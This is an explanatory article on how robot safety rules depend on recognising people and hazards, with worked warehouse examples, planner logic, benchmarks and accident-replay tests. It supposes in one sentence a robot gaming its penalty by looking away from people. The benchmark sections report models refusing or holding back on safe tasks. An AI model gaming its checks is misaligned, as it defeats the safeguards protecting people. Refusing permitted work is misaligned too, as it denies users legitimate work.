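# Robot safety rules that depend on recognising the situation, and what happens when recognition fails

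## How a robot's safety rule depends on what the robot recognises

A robot safety rule limits what a robot may do so that it does not hurt people. The best-known example is the First Law of Robotics, from Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942), under which a robot "may not injure a human being" or stand by while someone gets hurt. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) points out that Asimov wrote his laws as a literary device to show how such a system goes wrong. Engineers have still used them. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to build the First Law into planning software, and *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes Asimov's laws among its hand-written "constitutions", which are sets of plain-language rules for robots.

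Storing a rule against harming people in a robot's memory does nothing by itself. To follow it, the robot's software would have to determine before each movement what counts as a person, whether one is present, what the movement will cause, and whether that outcome is harm.

People have to define "human" and "harm" in advance, which is harder than it looks. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a robot may have the wrong definition of "human", or bad information about who is one. Some of Asimov's later stories are about robots that do harm without knowing it. A literal reading of his First Law would forbid sudden braking even to avoid a crash, because the whiplash that passengers get from hard braking counts as harm.

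The robot has to work out from sensor data whether a person is present and what the action will do. It has to do this many times a second, while it and the person may both be moving. *Recognition* here means working out from sensor data what is around the robot and what is going on.

Weld and Etzioni did not address recognition. Their planner starts with complete and correct information about the world, nothing changes except through the planner's own actions, and every action has a predictable effect. These simplifications were usual in planning research at the time and let the two researchers make some progress on harm. They end their paper by asking how to weaken the assumptions of "a static world and complete information", a question they rank above the others they leave open.

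### From the sensor to the motors

A mobile robot is carrying a stack of cartons down a warehouse aisle where a worker is kneeling behind a pallet to reach the bottom shelf. The robot's only rule is to stop if a person is within two metres. This rule is a *safety constraint*, which consists of a condition and the actions it forbids or requires. The condition, "a person is within two metres", is called the *trigger condition*, and the constraint has no effect until the robot recognises that the condition is met.

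*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, divides a robot's work into a cycle of See, Think and Act. The cycle consists of smaller steps, and the robot in the aisle can miss or lose track of the kneeling worker at nearly any of them.

A robot's sensors return only measurements, such as distances from a laser scanner or pixels from a camera, and software has to identify people from these. If a sensor misses something, the software can only guess at it. According to *Obstacle detection*, a manual page from the warehouse robot manufacturer MiR, the safety scanners sit 200 mm above the floor and detect only objects that cross that horizontal plane. A kneeling worker's thighs cross the plane, but the shins and feet lie along the floor, mostly below it. MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection* tells customers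 that the robot's stopping zones take no account of feet and that staff should wear safety shoes.

Detection software then searches the measurements for objects. A typical camera detector draws a box around each candidate and gives it a confidence score, and the robot discards the boxes that score too low. Detectors are more likely to miss people who are kneeling. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) rendered 200 construction scenes with the same human figures, first standing and then in poses that included kneeling and bending. Their detector's recall, the share of people it finds, was about 17 percentage points lower with the second set of poses. A crouching figure is shorter in the image, which explains some of the drop but apparently not most of it. In a subset of uncrowded figures, the gap was 29 points before the team matched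 the figures' heights and 18 or 25 points afterwards, depending on which figures they resized. The scenes were simulated and the team had fine-tuned the detector on only 200 images, so the exact figure probably does not carry over to a commercial product. The finding that recall drops is more likely to carry over, because a general-purpose detector with no construction training also lost about 15 points.

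Classification attaches a label such as person, pallet or forklift, often in the same step as detection. Many robots do without it. For *From complexity to commercial readiness*, Moe and Greenberg (2025) interviewed sixteen robotics professionals whose work covered twelve commercial robots. Five of the robots had no person detection, five treated all people as one class, and two, both self-driving vehicles, distinguished between different kinds of people. On a robot without a "person" label, the two-metre rule could never trigger as written, so the designers would have to write "if anything is within two metres" instead.

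Tracking links detections over time, so the robot has one worker with a position and a speed instead of a new set of boxes for each camera frame. It can also continue a track when detections are missed. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) describes a tracker for pedestrian video that does this for at most two missed detections, at 0.4 seconds a step. Prediction then extends the track into the near future. The kneeling worker has a speed of zero, so a predictor that assumes constant velocity will predict that the worker stays on the floor indefinitely, although people who kneel do get up, sometimes backwards into the aisle.

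All this produces the *state estimate*, the robot's current best description of its surroundings. A planner uses the estimate to choose a path, and controllers turn the path into commands to the wheel motors. As the robot moves, its sensors pick up new data and the cycle repeats. In practice the parts run independently, at different rates. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor drone in which the object detector runs about 30 times a second, the planner runs 10 times and the 3D map updates twice. If a warehouse robot's map were that slow, the robot would cover 75 centimetres between updates when travelling at 1.5 metres per second.

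### What the constraint reads

The two-metre rule may be part of the planner or of a *safety filter*, a separate component that checks each proposed action before it reaches the motors and blocks or changes any action that would violate a constraint. In either place, the rule's only information about the aisle is the state estimate. A filter with its own sensor still relies on an estimate, though that estimate may well be better.

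Some notation helps. Write $s$ for the true state of the aisle, $o$ for the observation that the sensors return, and $\hat{s}$ for the state estimate that the software computes from $o$:

$$s \rightarrow o \rightarrow \hat{s}$$

Let $a$ be an action that the planner proposes. The designers want the robot to take $a$ only if $a$ is safe in $s$, but the constraint they can build permits $a$ only if $a$ is safe in $\hat{s}$.

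Checking an action $a$ against the robot's estimate $\hat{s}$ gives the same result as checking it against the true situation $s$, as long as $\hat{s}$ is right about whatever the rule depends on (it can be wrong about the colour of the cartons). Otherwise, $a$ may be safe in $\hat{s}$ but harmful in $s$, and the robot can drive into a worker while satisfying its constraint. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, call this a "false certification of safety" and stress that a moderate error is enough to cause it when the robot is close to the limit. Suppose the robot must stop when a worker is less than 2 metres away. If the worker is 1.9 metres away and the robot estimates 2.1 metres, it won't stop. The same 20-centimetre error at a distance of ten metres would not affect what the robot does.

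The map used by MiR's commercial robots can contain forbidden zones, for example around a staircase, but in its manual, MiR tells customers to put up physical barriers and not rely on the zones for safety. One reason is localisation error. The rule "stay out of the zone" is sound, but the robot applies it to its calculated position, so it can drive into a zone when it wrongly places itself outside.

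Adding a second check does not protect against a wrong estimate if both checks use that estimate. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an impact shifts a robot's camera mount. The estimate now places an obstacle farther from the path than it really is, so the planner picks a route with too little clearance, and a collision monitor that uses the same estimate may accept it. Then the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, and the planner has only the old, wrong estimate. A second camera elsewhere, or a proximity sensor that does not share the fault, could interrupt this sequence if it covers the right area and the robot still has room to stop. An estimate can also become wrong as it ages. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that the robot and its surroundings keep changing while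 the software senses and computes, so a target that was right when the robot chose it can be out of date before the robot moves.

### Missed detections and false alarms

A *missed detection*, or false negative, occurs when the robot fails to register a hazard or person that is present, and a *false alarm* occurs when it registers one that is not. In the aisle, a missed detection leaves the kneeling worker out of $\hat{s}$, while a false alarm adds a worker to $\hat{s}$ where there is only a jacket on a hook. Both errors happen with ordinary equipment. One warehouse engineer told Moe and Greenberg that stacks of boxes often hide all but a person's head or another body part, which causes "a lot of false negative detections". MiR warns that strong direct light can make its scanners register obstacles that are not there.

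A false alarm makes the robot stop unnecessarily and deliver its cartons late, whereas a missed detection can end in a crushed leg. Yet under a simple rule such as "if a person is near, stop", the robot keeps going whenever it detects nobody. Taiwo and Ekechi tested a stop-or-proceed rule with this default, in which the decision was to proceed if the camera system produced no estimate of a person. They used recorded pedestrian video and simulated stationary robots. The detector found 43% of the people in one scene and 26% in another, and missed detections caused more of the missed danger than misjudged positions did. The cameras looked down from a height, which suits this detector poorly, so those percentages should not be expected from a robot with a camera at waist level, but proceeding by default would be just as risky there.

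An unnecessary stop, however, does not prove that recognition produced a false alarm. Taiwo and Ekechi also tested a rule that measured only the sideways distance to a person and ignored depth. They gave it hand-annotated positions, so recognition played no part. The rule missed no danger, but between 68% and 94% of its stops were unnecessary because it halted the robot for people far down the walkway, which a better camera would not have prevented.

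### Failures of recognition, of the rule and of enforcement

The same distinction matters more when someone gets hurt, since the repair depends on where the fault lay.

A *recognition failure* occurs when a safety rule fails only because the robot's estimate of the state is wrong. For example, the robot's detector labels the kneeling worker as a carton, so the two-metre rule never triggers and the robot drives on.

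In a *rule failure*, the rule would have allowed or caused the harm even if the state estimate had been right. For example, the robot detects the worker correctly and brakes hard at two metres, as the rule requires, and the top carton flies off the stack and hits the worker.

In an *enforcement failure*, the robot recognises the situation and the rule covers it, but the robot does not follow the rule. For example, the software sends the stop command in time, but the wheels skid on a wet floor.

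If the robot took action $a$ and someone got hurt, we can use this notation to identify what failed. Recognition failed if the rule permitted $a$ in $\hat{s}$ but would have forbidden it in $s$. The rule failed if it permitted $a$ in $\hat{s}$ and would also have permitted it in $s$. Enforcement failed if the rule forbade $a$ in $\hat{s}$ but the robot did it anyway. A bad estimate and a bad rule can coincide, which these definitions count as a rule failure because a perfect estimate would not have prevented the injury. MiR's warning about forbidden zones mentions both localisation errors, which are recognition failures, and blocked wheels, which are enforcement failures.

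### Why robots now need more recognition

For a long time, industrial robots needed to recognise very little. A fixed arm repeated its motions in a space that engineers had arranged around it, and Gammelli and colleagues describe the classic production line as one "designed to admit no surprises". A fence kept people out, and a switch that didn't need to recognise anyone could cut the power when somebody opened the gate.

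Fences are still used. Two of the logistics engineers in Moe and Greenberg's interviews argued for separating people from robots, and one expected the industry to remove pedestrians from robot areas to improve performance as well as safety. But another interviewee pointed out that nobody can fence off a self-driving car, and the same is true of a delivery robot on a pavement or a humanoid robot in a kitchen.

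Robots that take instructions in ordinary language can be given an open-ended range of tasks, so their safety rules must consider more than distance to a person. A student project at Carnegie Mellon University gives the example of pouring water, which is harmless over a cup but dangerous beside a power outlet. Lifting an open container with something in it also carries different risks from lifting a closed, rigid box. A rule that distinguishes these cases needs a state estimate that includes outlets, lids and contents, and a camera cannot capture all of this. Gao and colleagues note that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain.

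Many of these newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a verbal instruction and produce movements directly. Gammelli and colleagues argue that such a model blurs the boundaries between See, Think and Act without removing the need for any of them. This blurring complicates safety constraints. Checking the condition "a person is within two metres" requires an explicit estimate of where the person is, and if the model does not produce one, the designers have to add a component that does.

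## Writing a rule about harm in terms a robot can detect

Before building such a component, designers have to decide what it should detect and what the robot should do when the answer is uncertain. Both decisions affect the wording of the rule, which can refer to the facts, to the robot's beliefs or to its evidence. Designers also have to choose the terms of the trigger condition, and a robot can measure its distance from an object far more easily than it can tell whether someone is about to get hurt.

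### Facts, beliefs or evidence

In Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), the detective Elijah Baley investigates a murder on the planet Solaria. He points out that a robot can break the First Law without knowing it. Someone could order a robot to add a substance to a person's food, and it would obey if it did not know the substance was poison. A murderer could also split the job among several robots so that none of them could recognise that its own part would contribute to harm. Baley therefore restates the law to say that a robot may do nothing that, "to its knowledge", will harm a human being.

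A rule about harm written in terms of what a robot can detect accurately describes Asimov's robots, but it is a bad safety rule because a robot can obey it perfectly while a person dies. The simplest constraints on real robots have the same form, because they check an action $a$ only against the robot's state estimate $\hat{s}$.

A rule about beliefs also rewards a robot for not looking. If the kneeling worker is missing from $\hat{s}$, the rule allows the robot to drive on, and switching off the camera would keep all workers out of $\hat{s}$. Engineers wouldn't do that on purpose, but they could easily build a milder version by accident. Taiwo and Ekechi's stop-or-proceed rule, which defaults to proceeding, is one example. A robot that learns by trial and error, and loses points each time it passes close to a person it has detected, could raise its score by learning to point its camera elsewhere.

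A rule about the facts would forbid $a$ if $a$ is harmful in the true state $s$. The robot cannot check this while it is running, but the rule is still useful to people who can, such as investigators with a good recording of an accident or engineers whose simulator stores the position of every simulated person.

A rule about evidence depends on how much the robot has observed. Write $S(o)$ for the set of states that the observation $o$ leaves reasonably possible. The robot may take $a$ only if

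$$a \text{ is safe in every } s' \in S(o).$$

Suppose the robot's sensors cannot detect anything on the floor behind the worker's pallet. The state estimate contains no person, so a rule about beliefs lets the robot keep its speed. But $S(o)$ includes states in which somebody is kneeling there, so the rule about evidence requires the robot to slow down, or move to where it can see behind the pallet, before it passes. Switching off the camera would make $S(o)$ larger and leave the robot with fewer permitted actions, so the robot benefits from looking.

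This means the robot must look for danger and have a default for when looking doesn't settle the matter. The safety rules for a humanoid robot in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) include such a default, which requires the robot to stop if its camera disconnects. The duty to look also needs a limit. Weld and Etzioni warned that an agent required to prevent harm might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. Someone also has to choose how improbable a state must be before $S(o)$ can leave it out, and that choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

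Moral philosophers have a parallel debate about the word "ought". Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, begins with a driver who considers speeding through a familiar junction in the middle of the night. Suppose that no car is coming, but the driver cannot know that. Objectivists hold that the right act is the one that would in fact turn out best, so speeding may be right. Subjectivists hold that the right act depends on what the driver believes. Prospectivists, including Mason, hold that the right act is the one it would be rational to choose given what the driver can know.

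Much of the recent debate concerns a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, can give a patient with a minor skin complaint one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. In fact B is the cure. Objectivism seems to imply that Jill ought to prescribe B. Jackson thinks she clearly ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that A is not the best of the three.

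Robots can face a choice with the same structure. Suppose a worker is kneeling behind one of two pallets, and the robot can pass at full speed on the left, pass at full speed on the right, or creep forward. One fast route is the best option, and the other would crush the worker's leg. The robot should creep forward, even though that is certain to be second best. A planner that acts on the single most probable state estimate has no basis for choosing to creep.

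The philosopher Fred Feldman describes a case like Jackson's but insists that the right thing to do is whatever would actually be best. Mason agrees that the example alone does not refute Feldman, and allows that people use "right" in several senses. If Jill later learns that B was the cure, she can naturally say that B would have been the right choice, because she wants to do better next time. An accident investigator uses the word in the same way. For the decision itself, Mason defends a standard based on what a reasonable person would believe in the circumstances, rather than on what someone actually believes, because actual beliefs "could be crazy". A robot's detector can be similarly wrong, for example by labelling a worker as a carton.

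Mason concedes that this standard cannot guide someone who is not reasonable enough to apply it. This matters more for robots than for doctors, because a robot cannot compute what a reasonable agent would do on the evidence. Its designers have to do that reasoning beforehand and give the robot a default.

The law of war has a default of this kind. Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, anyone who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 57 also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are not civilian. In *The Naked Sun*, Baley imagines the opposite default. A crewless warship with a robot brain could assume that every other ship is crewless too, and kill people without knowing they existed. For the warehouse robot, a version of the civilian presumption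 would be "treat an unidentified object as a person until the evidence shows otherwise". The robot would then stop for the jacket on the hook, and the warehouse's operators would have to accept such unnecessary stops.

### From contact force to harm

Designers who have chosen a sensible default still need a trigger condition. They can define it in terms close to what sensors measure or close to what people care about, but seldom in terms that are close to both.

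| Trigger condition | Example | What it protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force or distance | The arm meets more resistance than a set limit, or an object is within 50 cm | Anyone the robot touches or comes close to | Injury at first touch from a blade or hot pan; harm at a distance, such as a falling carton |
| Occupied space | Something is in the path ahead | Anyone who shows up in the sensor data, whatever their posture or clothing | People outside the sensor's view; dangers outside the path |
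| Person | A person is within two metres | People the detector recognises, while the robot can still work right beside shelves | People the detector misses or the definition excludes |
| Situation | A bus is unloading children | People who are not yet visible but may soon appear | The same danger in a form that nobody listed |
| Harm | This action would injure someone | Everyone, in principle | Nothing in principle, but no sensor measures harm |

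Bajrami and colleagues divide this range into *hard* and *context-dependent* constraints. A constraint is hard if its trigger and required response are both tests on variables the robot measures, so that a program can decide from the log whether the robot complied. "Do not hand the tool blade-first" is context-dependent because applying it requires knowing what the scene means, which no measured variable captures directly.

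The division is not entirely clean. One of their hard constraints limits the humanoid to 30% of its top speed when the "human distance" is under one metre. This is the distance to the nearest person the camera software has detected, so if the software misses somebody, the log will show full compliance even if the robot hits them. Judging even a numerical trigger condition therefore requires knowing which program computes each of its variables.

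Designers often use a proxy, a property that is easy to detect and usually accompanies the one they care about. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a specialist in rescue robots recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was avoiding heat sources. People are usually warmer than their surroundings, so the proxy would work much of the time, though presumably not for somebody in thick insulated clothing or in a very hot room.

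A proxy can also leave people unprotected while working exactly as specified. In Asimov's later novels, the Solarians tell their robots that only people who speak with a Solarian accent are human, so the robots can harm visitors from other planets without violating the First Law. This is a rule failure because the robots identify the accent correctly. If the rule had protected all human beings and the robots had merely used accent as a clue, the same harm would be a recognition failure, and the repair would fall to whoever built the detector instead of whoever wrote the definition. In real robots, a detector that works well only on standing adults has a similar effect on a worker who kneels.

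A rule about people can also trigger too late. When a self-driving car approaches a bus that is letting children off, every child in view may be safely on the pavement while another, hidden behind the bus, is about to run across the road. A rule triggered by the situation can slow the car before that child appears. Some school buses have flashing lights and a stop sign that swings out, which are much easier to detect than the fact that children are getting off. A parent's car has no such signals, so a rule that relied on them would not protect children getting out of it.

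A rule about harm itself would cover all these cases, but it requires a prediction of what each action will cause, often from a learned model, and a definition of harm that does not forbid too much. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* gives the example of a robot that follows Asimov's laws strictly and refuses to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. A language model amended the First Law to allow for minimising harm. The amended law would let the robot operate, but would also require it to weigh one harm against another.

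Designers can combine several kinds of trigger. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's robot safeguards to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, none of which is a perfect barrier alone. A robot might have a rule about situations, a rule about people, and a force limit that still applies when the robot recognises neither the situation nor the person.

It also makes sense to use different software for different triggers. Bajrami and colleagues recommend that deterministic code enforce the hard constraints and that a language model handle only the context-dependent ones. They tested four language models by giving each one five hard constraints and typed sensor readings in sessions of 100 commands. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash committed few violations or none, but GPT-4o-mini committed up to 13 in a session. Newer models have since overtaken these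 small ones, but a few lines of conventional code would have committed no violations on the same readings.

### Harm as a logical constraint on a planner

Weld and Etzioni wrote their version of the First Law for a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. They provided two kinds of constraint and left the user to fill in the conditions that matter, rather than attempting a general definition of harm.

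The stronger kind, *dont-disturb*, names a condition $C$ that the planner must not make false. Let $W_0$ be the description of the world at the start, and $W_j$ the description after the $j$th action. A plan with $n$ actions satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if, for every $j$ from 1 to $n$ and every way $\theta$ of filling in $C$ with particular objects,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta, \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta.$$

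The symbol $\models$ means that the statement on the right follows from the description on the left. So whatever met the condition at the start must still meet it after every action. The planner does not have to repair violations that existed at the start.

The weaker kind, *restore*, covers tidiness, such as closing drawers and hanging up phones. The condition only has to hold again in $W_n$, when the plan is finished, and it does not apply if the goal contradicts it. The order of priority is therefore dont-disturb constraints, then human orders, then restore constraints.

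Weld and Etzioni's main example is a software agent with orders to free up disk space. Its dont-disturb constraint is that every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape. When the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex, it compares each effect of the deletion with the constraint and finds that the deletion causes a violation unless the file is on tape. The planner then has up to four options:

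- *Disavow* the violation, if the effect was already true at the start. This would apply if the file had already gone, but it has not.
- *Confront* it, if the harmful effect happens only under some circumstance. The planner adds the goal of making sure that the circumstance does not hold when it acts. Deletion is unconditional, so this does not help either.
- *Evade* it, by making another part of the constraint true. Here the planner can copy the file to tape first.
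- *Refuse* the action and search for another way to free up space.

The check is fast enough for a planner to run every time it considers a new action, because its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

The same scheme works for the warehouse. The designers could write dont-disturb(uninjured($p$)) for every person $p$, and specify that the action "drive down the aisle" has a conditional effect that if $p$ is in the aisle, $p$ is no longer uninjured. The planner would confront this effect by adding the goal that $p$ not be in the aisle when the robot drives. To achieve that goal, the robot might sound a horn and wait.

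That works if $W_0$ includes the kneeling worker. But Weld and Etzioni's planner assumes its information is complete, so it treats an aisle with no listed person as empty. If the worker is missing from $W_0$, the new goal seems to be met already and the plan passes the check. The proof is valid, but it applies to a world without the worker. When information is complete and correct, the facts, the robot's beliefs and its evidence are the same, so Weld and Etzioni never faced the choice between them that designers of real robots face.

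They also assume that nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. Under that assumption, a planner that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so refusing is always safe. But in a real aisle, the worker can stand up and step back into a robot that has no time left to stop.

### Plain-language rules and the models that apply them

A user of dont-disturb has to write out every condition in logic, and a kitchen contains too many hazards for that. With vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, designers can write a rule in ordinary words instead, and the model decides whether a proposed action would violate it. The same model then both recognises the scene and interprets the rule, so it is harder to tell which step failed.

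Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in March 2025 with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tests how well models judge whether an instruction is undesirable or violates a given constitution. The team compares the models' answers with human judgements. For one part of the benchmark, the team took video frames of everyday scenes in homes and offices and had an image generator add something that made the scene hazardous, such as a small child or a chainsaw. A model then wrote a context and a set of instructions for each picture. Another part consists of written scenarios based on injury reports from US hospital emergency departments.

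Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time with no written rules. With Asimov's Three Laws in the prompt, agreement was 85.1%, and the best constitution in the main results reached 88.8%. Guessing would give about 50%. In ordinary use, then, most of the agreement came from the model's own judgement, and written rules added about five points at most. Rules mattered far more when the model was prompted to treat good as bad and bad as good. Agreement then fell to 33.6% without rules, but stayed at 80.9% with a constitution of 128 heavily amended rules, about 300,000 characters long.

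In a live trial over a video call, the model objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It had recognised the banana correctly but wrongly classed it as fragile.

The more serious limitation for a safeguard that depends on recognition is that a model can often judge the instructions without looking at the picture. Swinging a chainsaw around, for example, is dangerous in almost any room. The team acknowledged this and collected a further 59 everyday scenes by hand, with instructions such as "place finger under this", which nobody can judge without the image.

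*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, ASIMOV-2.0, which is based on the same kind of hospital reports but presents some scenarios as text and others as short generated videos. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% at naming the most likely injury in a written scenario. All three were less accurate on video, where the team reports a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, 40% for GPT-5 and a smaller one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

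Jindal and colleagues also had models mark the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by up to 0.75 seconds on average. A warehouse robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers more than a metre in that time. In a third test, the researchers gave each model a picture of several objects and a physical limit, such as a maximum weight, and asked it to point to the objects it could safely handle. The models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

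Newer models still struggle with a more demanding test. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with a choice of responses. Given a single image, a model can proceed, refuse, ask for missing information, or proceed under stated safety constraints. Given a sequence of images from a task in progress, it can also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a person. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right response, identifies the risk where there is one, and proposes a workable next step. The highest scorer, Claude Opus 5.5, answered 56.1% of the 1,092 single-image tasks and 61.5% of the 540 sequences correctly.

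The mistakes leaned heavily towards caution. On single images, Claude Opus 5.5 proceeded in only 4.6% of the cases that called for a refusal, a question or a constraint, but it held back in 49.2% of the cases where it could safely have proceeded. A small model that the team trained on 40,000 safety examples never proceeded with a sequence that called for intervention, but it still held back on 71.9% of the harmless ones.

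Cui and colleagues also tested how much the images contributed. On the single-image tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% with the image and instruction and 32.3% with the instruction alone, so a good part of a model's score can come from guessing what usually goes wrong in that kind of task. The images mattered more in the sequence tasks, where removing them lowered the model's score from 57.4% to 22.2%.

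None of these scores measures how well a rule works when recognition is poor, partly because of how the researchers chose their images. Cui and colleagues used generated video and removed frames with motion blur or with a key object hidden from view. Jindal and colleagues dropped image tests when human raters did not agree enough that a forbidden object was present. Both decisions make sense for a benchmark that needs reliable answers. But such filters remove images like that of a worker half hidden behind a pallet, so the scores are probably higher than the same models would achieve in a cluttered warehouse.

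The latest ASIMOV test, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to the way a robot works. It measures whether a model in charge of a robot refuses unsafe actions, can tell whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's newest model for this role beat its predecessor on tests of detecting nearby people and following safety instructions, and that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person was near and resumed work once the area was clear.

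Results from simulation may not carry over to hardware, however. *LEASH* (2026), which presents a set of safety checks for robots controlled by language models, tested tasks with a person present both in simulation and on a real robot arm. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined the tasks. On the real arm, every model except Grok 4.7 declined both tasks without moving. When asked why, the models cited camera accuracy and calibration error, which are sound reasons for doubt. The researchers suspect that built-in safety rules make the models too cautious around people. Whatever the cause, the simulated runs would have misled a customer about how the robot behaves near a person.

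### Hazards the rule's writer did not foresee

A list of rules covers only the hazards that somebody thought of. One response is to anticipate more hazards before the robot starts work. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* describes a process in which a language model invents a case where a rule fails, amends the rule to cover it, and repeats. After about ten rounds, the rules had become general and wordy. The paper concludes that no constitution can be perfect, because nobody can fully predict the future.

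Another response is to have the robot treat its own instructions as incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to robots that pursue a *reward function*, a formula that awards points for some outcomes and deducts them for others. A designer writes the formula with certain training scenarios in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour there. When the robot later meets something new, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain, the formula may produce bad behaviour. The paper proposes that the robot treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in the context of those training scenarios.

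Let $\tilde{r}$ be the reward that the designer wrote, $r^*$ the reward that the designer intended, and $\tilde{M}$ the training environment. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible intention:

$$P(r^* \mid \tilde{r}, \tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*, \tilde{M})\, P(r^*).$$

The last term is how plausible $r^*$ was before the robot considered the written reward. The term before it is the chance that a designer who intended $r^*$ would write $\tilde{r}$. The method assumes this chance is high when a robot that pursues $\tilde{r}$ in the training environment scores well under $r^*$.

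Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for each metre of pavement and 5 for each metre of grass. The designer tested it in summer and never thought about ice, so the robot loses no points for crossing ice. On a winter morning, a robot that takes its reward literally will head straight across a frozen pond. A robot that uses inverse reward design does not treat the zero as evidence that ice is harmless, because the training environment had no ice in it. The designer could have intended any value for ice, from a bonus to a penalty of 100 points, and the written reward would have worked just as well in the tests. The values for pavement and grass did affect the tests, so the robot can rely on them more.

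The robot then plans cautiously, for example by scoring each route on its worst result under any plausible intention. Crossing the pond might lose the robot 100 points a metre, so it stays on the pavement without anyone having to write a rule about ice. In experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach reduced the side effects of badly specified rewards.

Later work has mostly tried to get more information from the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the software ask the designer questions, chosen for how much the answers would reveal about the intended reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate reward for each of several environments instead of one formula for all of them. The method combines these rewards, treating each as a separate observation of the intended reward, which was less work for designers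 and produced better behaviour. A designer who had also tested the delivery robot in winter could then have written a separate reward for icy streets. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes inverse reward design as a procedure in which the system asks the user about the states it is most uncertain about. A delivery robot could then ask about the pond, if someone is available to answer.

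Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward worked well in training. If careless tests missed that the robot was already cutting corners around people, the method will treat that behaviour as what the designer wanted. Caution about everything new also causes needless delays, because most new things, such as an unfamiliar doormat, are harmless. Caution helps only if there is a familiar way round. The robot also has to register that it has met something new. If its camera software labels the frozen pond as pavement, the robot will apply the pavement value without extra caution and drive onto the ice.

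## Finding out whether recognition or the rule failed

If a delivery robot drives onto a frozen pond and falls through, the damage looks the same whether its camera software labelled the ice as pavement or its designer never thought about ice. The two failures need different fixes, so a company that buys a better detector when the robot had no rule about ice can have the same accident again.

### Replaying an accident with the true state

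Investigators can tell a recognition failure from a rule failure by re-running the accident with the true state $s$ in place of the robot's estimate $\hat{s}$. This *substitution test* has four steps:

1. Reconstruct the true state for each moment before the accident. The evidence has to come from somewhere other than the robot's own conclusions, such as security video, measurements of the scene, or raw sensor recordings that a person has gone through by hand.
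2. Compare the robot's actions with its rule, using the estimate it had at the time. If the rule forbade an action and the robot took it anyway, enforcement failed. This covers the case where the estimate was already right and the rule applied.
3. If the robot did follow its rule, put $s$ in place of $\hat{s}$ in a simulator, leave the planner, the rules and the brakes as they were, and run the event again.
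4. If the simulated robot now does no harm, recognition failed. If the harm still happens, the rule failed.

If the warehouse robot labelled the kneeling worker as a carton and then hit the worker, the investigators would change the label to "person" and rerun the simulation. Recognition failed if the robot now stops with its load intact, but the rule failed if the hard stop throws a carton at the worker.

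A replay depends on a guess about what people would have done. Once the simulated robot brakes earlier than the real one did, the recording of the worker is no longer reliable, because someone who hears a robot braking may stand up. It is better to simulate many versions of the worker's movements and report how many end safely.

Investigators also have to decide how much of the robot's perception to replace with the truth. They could correct only the label, or also the worker's position and speed, or also where the worker is about to go. If they add these corrections one at a time, the first one that makes the robot safe points to the part that needs repair. Timing matters too, because a robot that gets the truth five seconds before a collision may stop comfortably but have no good rule for what to do if it gets only one second's notice.

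Recognition may have failed even when the test shows that the rule did, so engineers should repair the rule and then rerun the event with the robot's original estimate. The test is harder to apply to a robot that runs on a single vision-language-action model, because there may be no separate estimate to overwrite. Investigators can edit the camera images to make the worker clearly visible, but they can't be certain that the model detected the change.

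### Feeding in wrong labels before deployment

Engineers can run the same test in reverse before anyone gets hurt. They start with simulated scenes in which the robot behaves safely when its estimate is correct. Then they keep the true state $s$ fixed, replace the estimate with a corrupted one, $e(s)$, and look for cases where the rule permits an action $a$ in $e(s)$ that is harmful in $s$. Deliberately introducing errors into a system is called *fault injection*, and when the error is a wrong label it is called *label-fault injection*.

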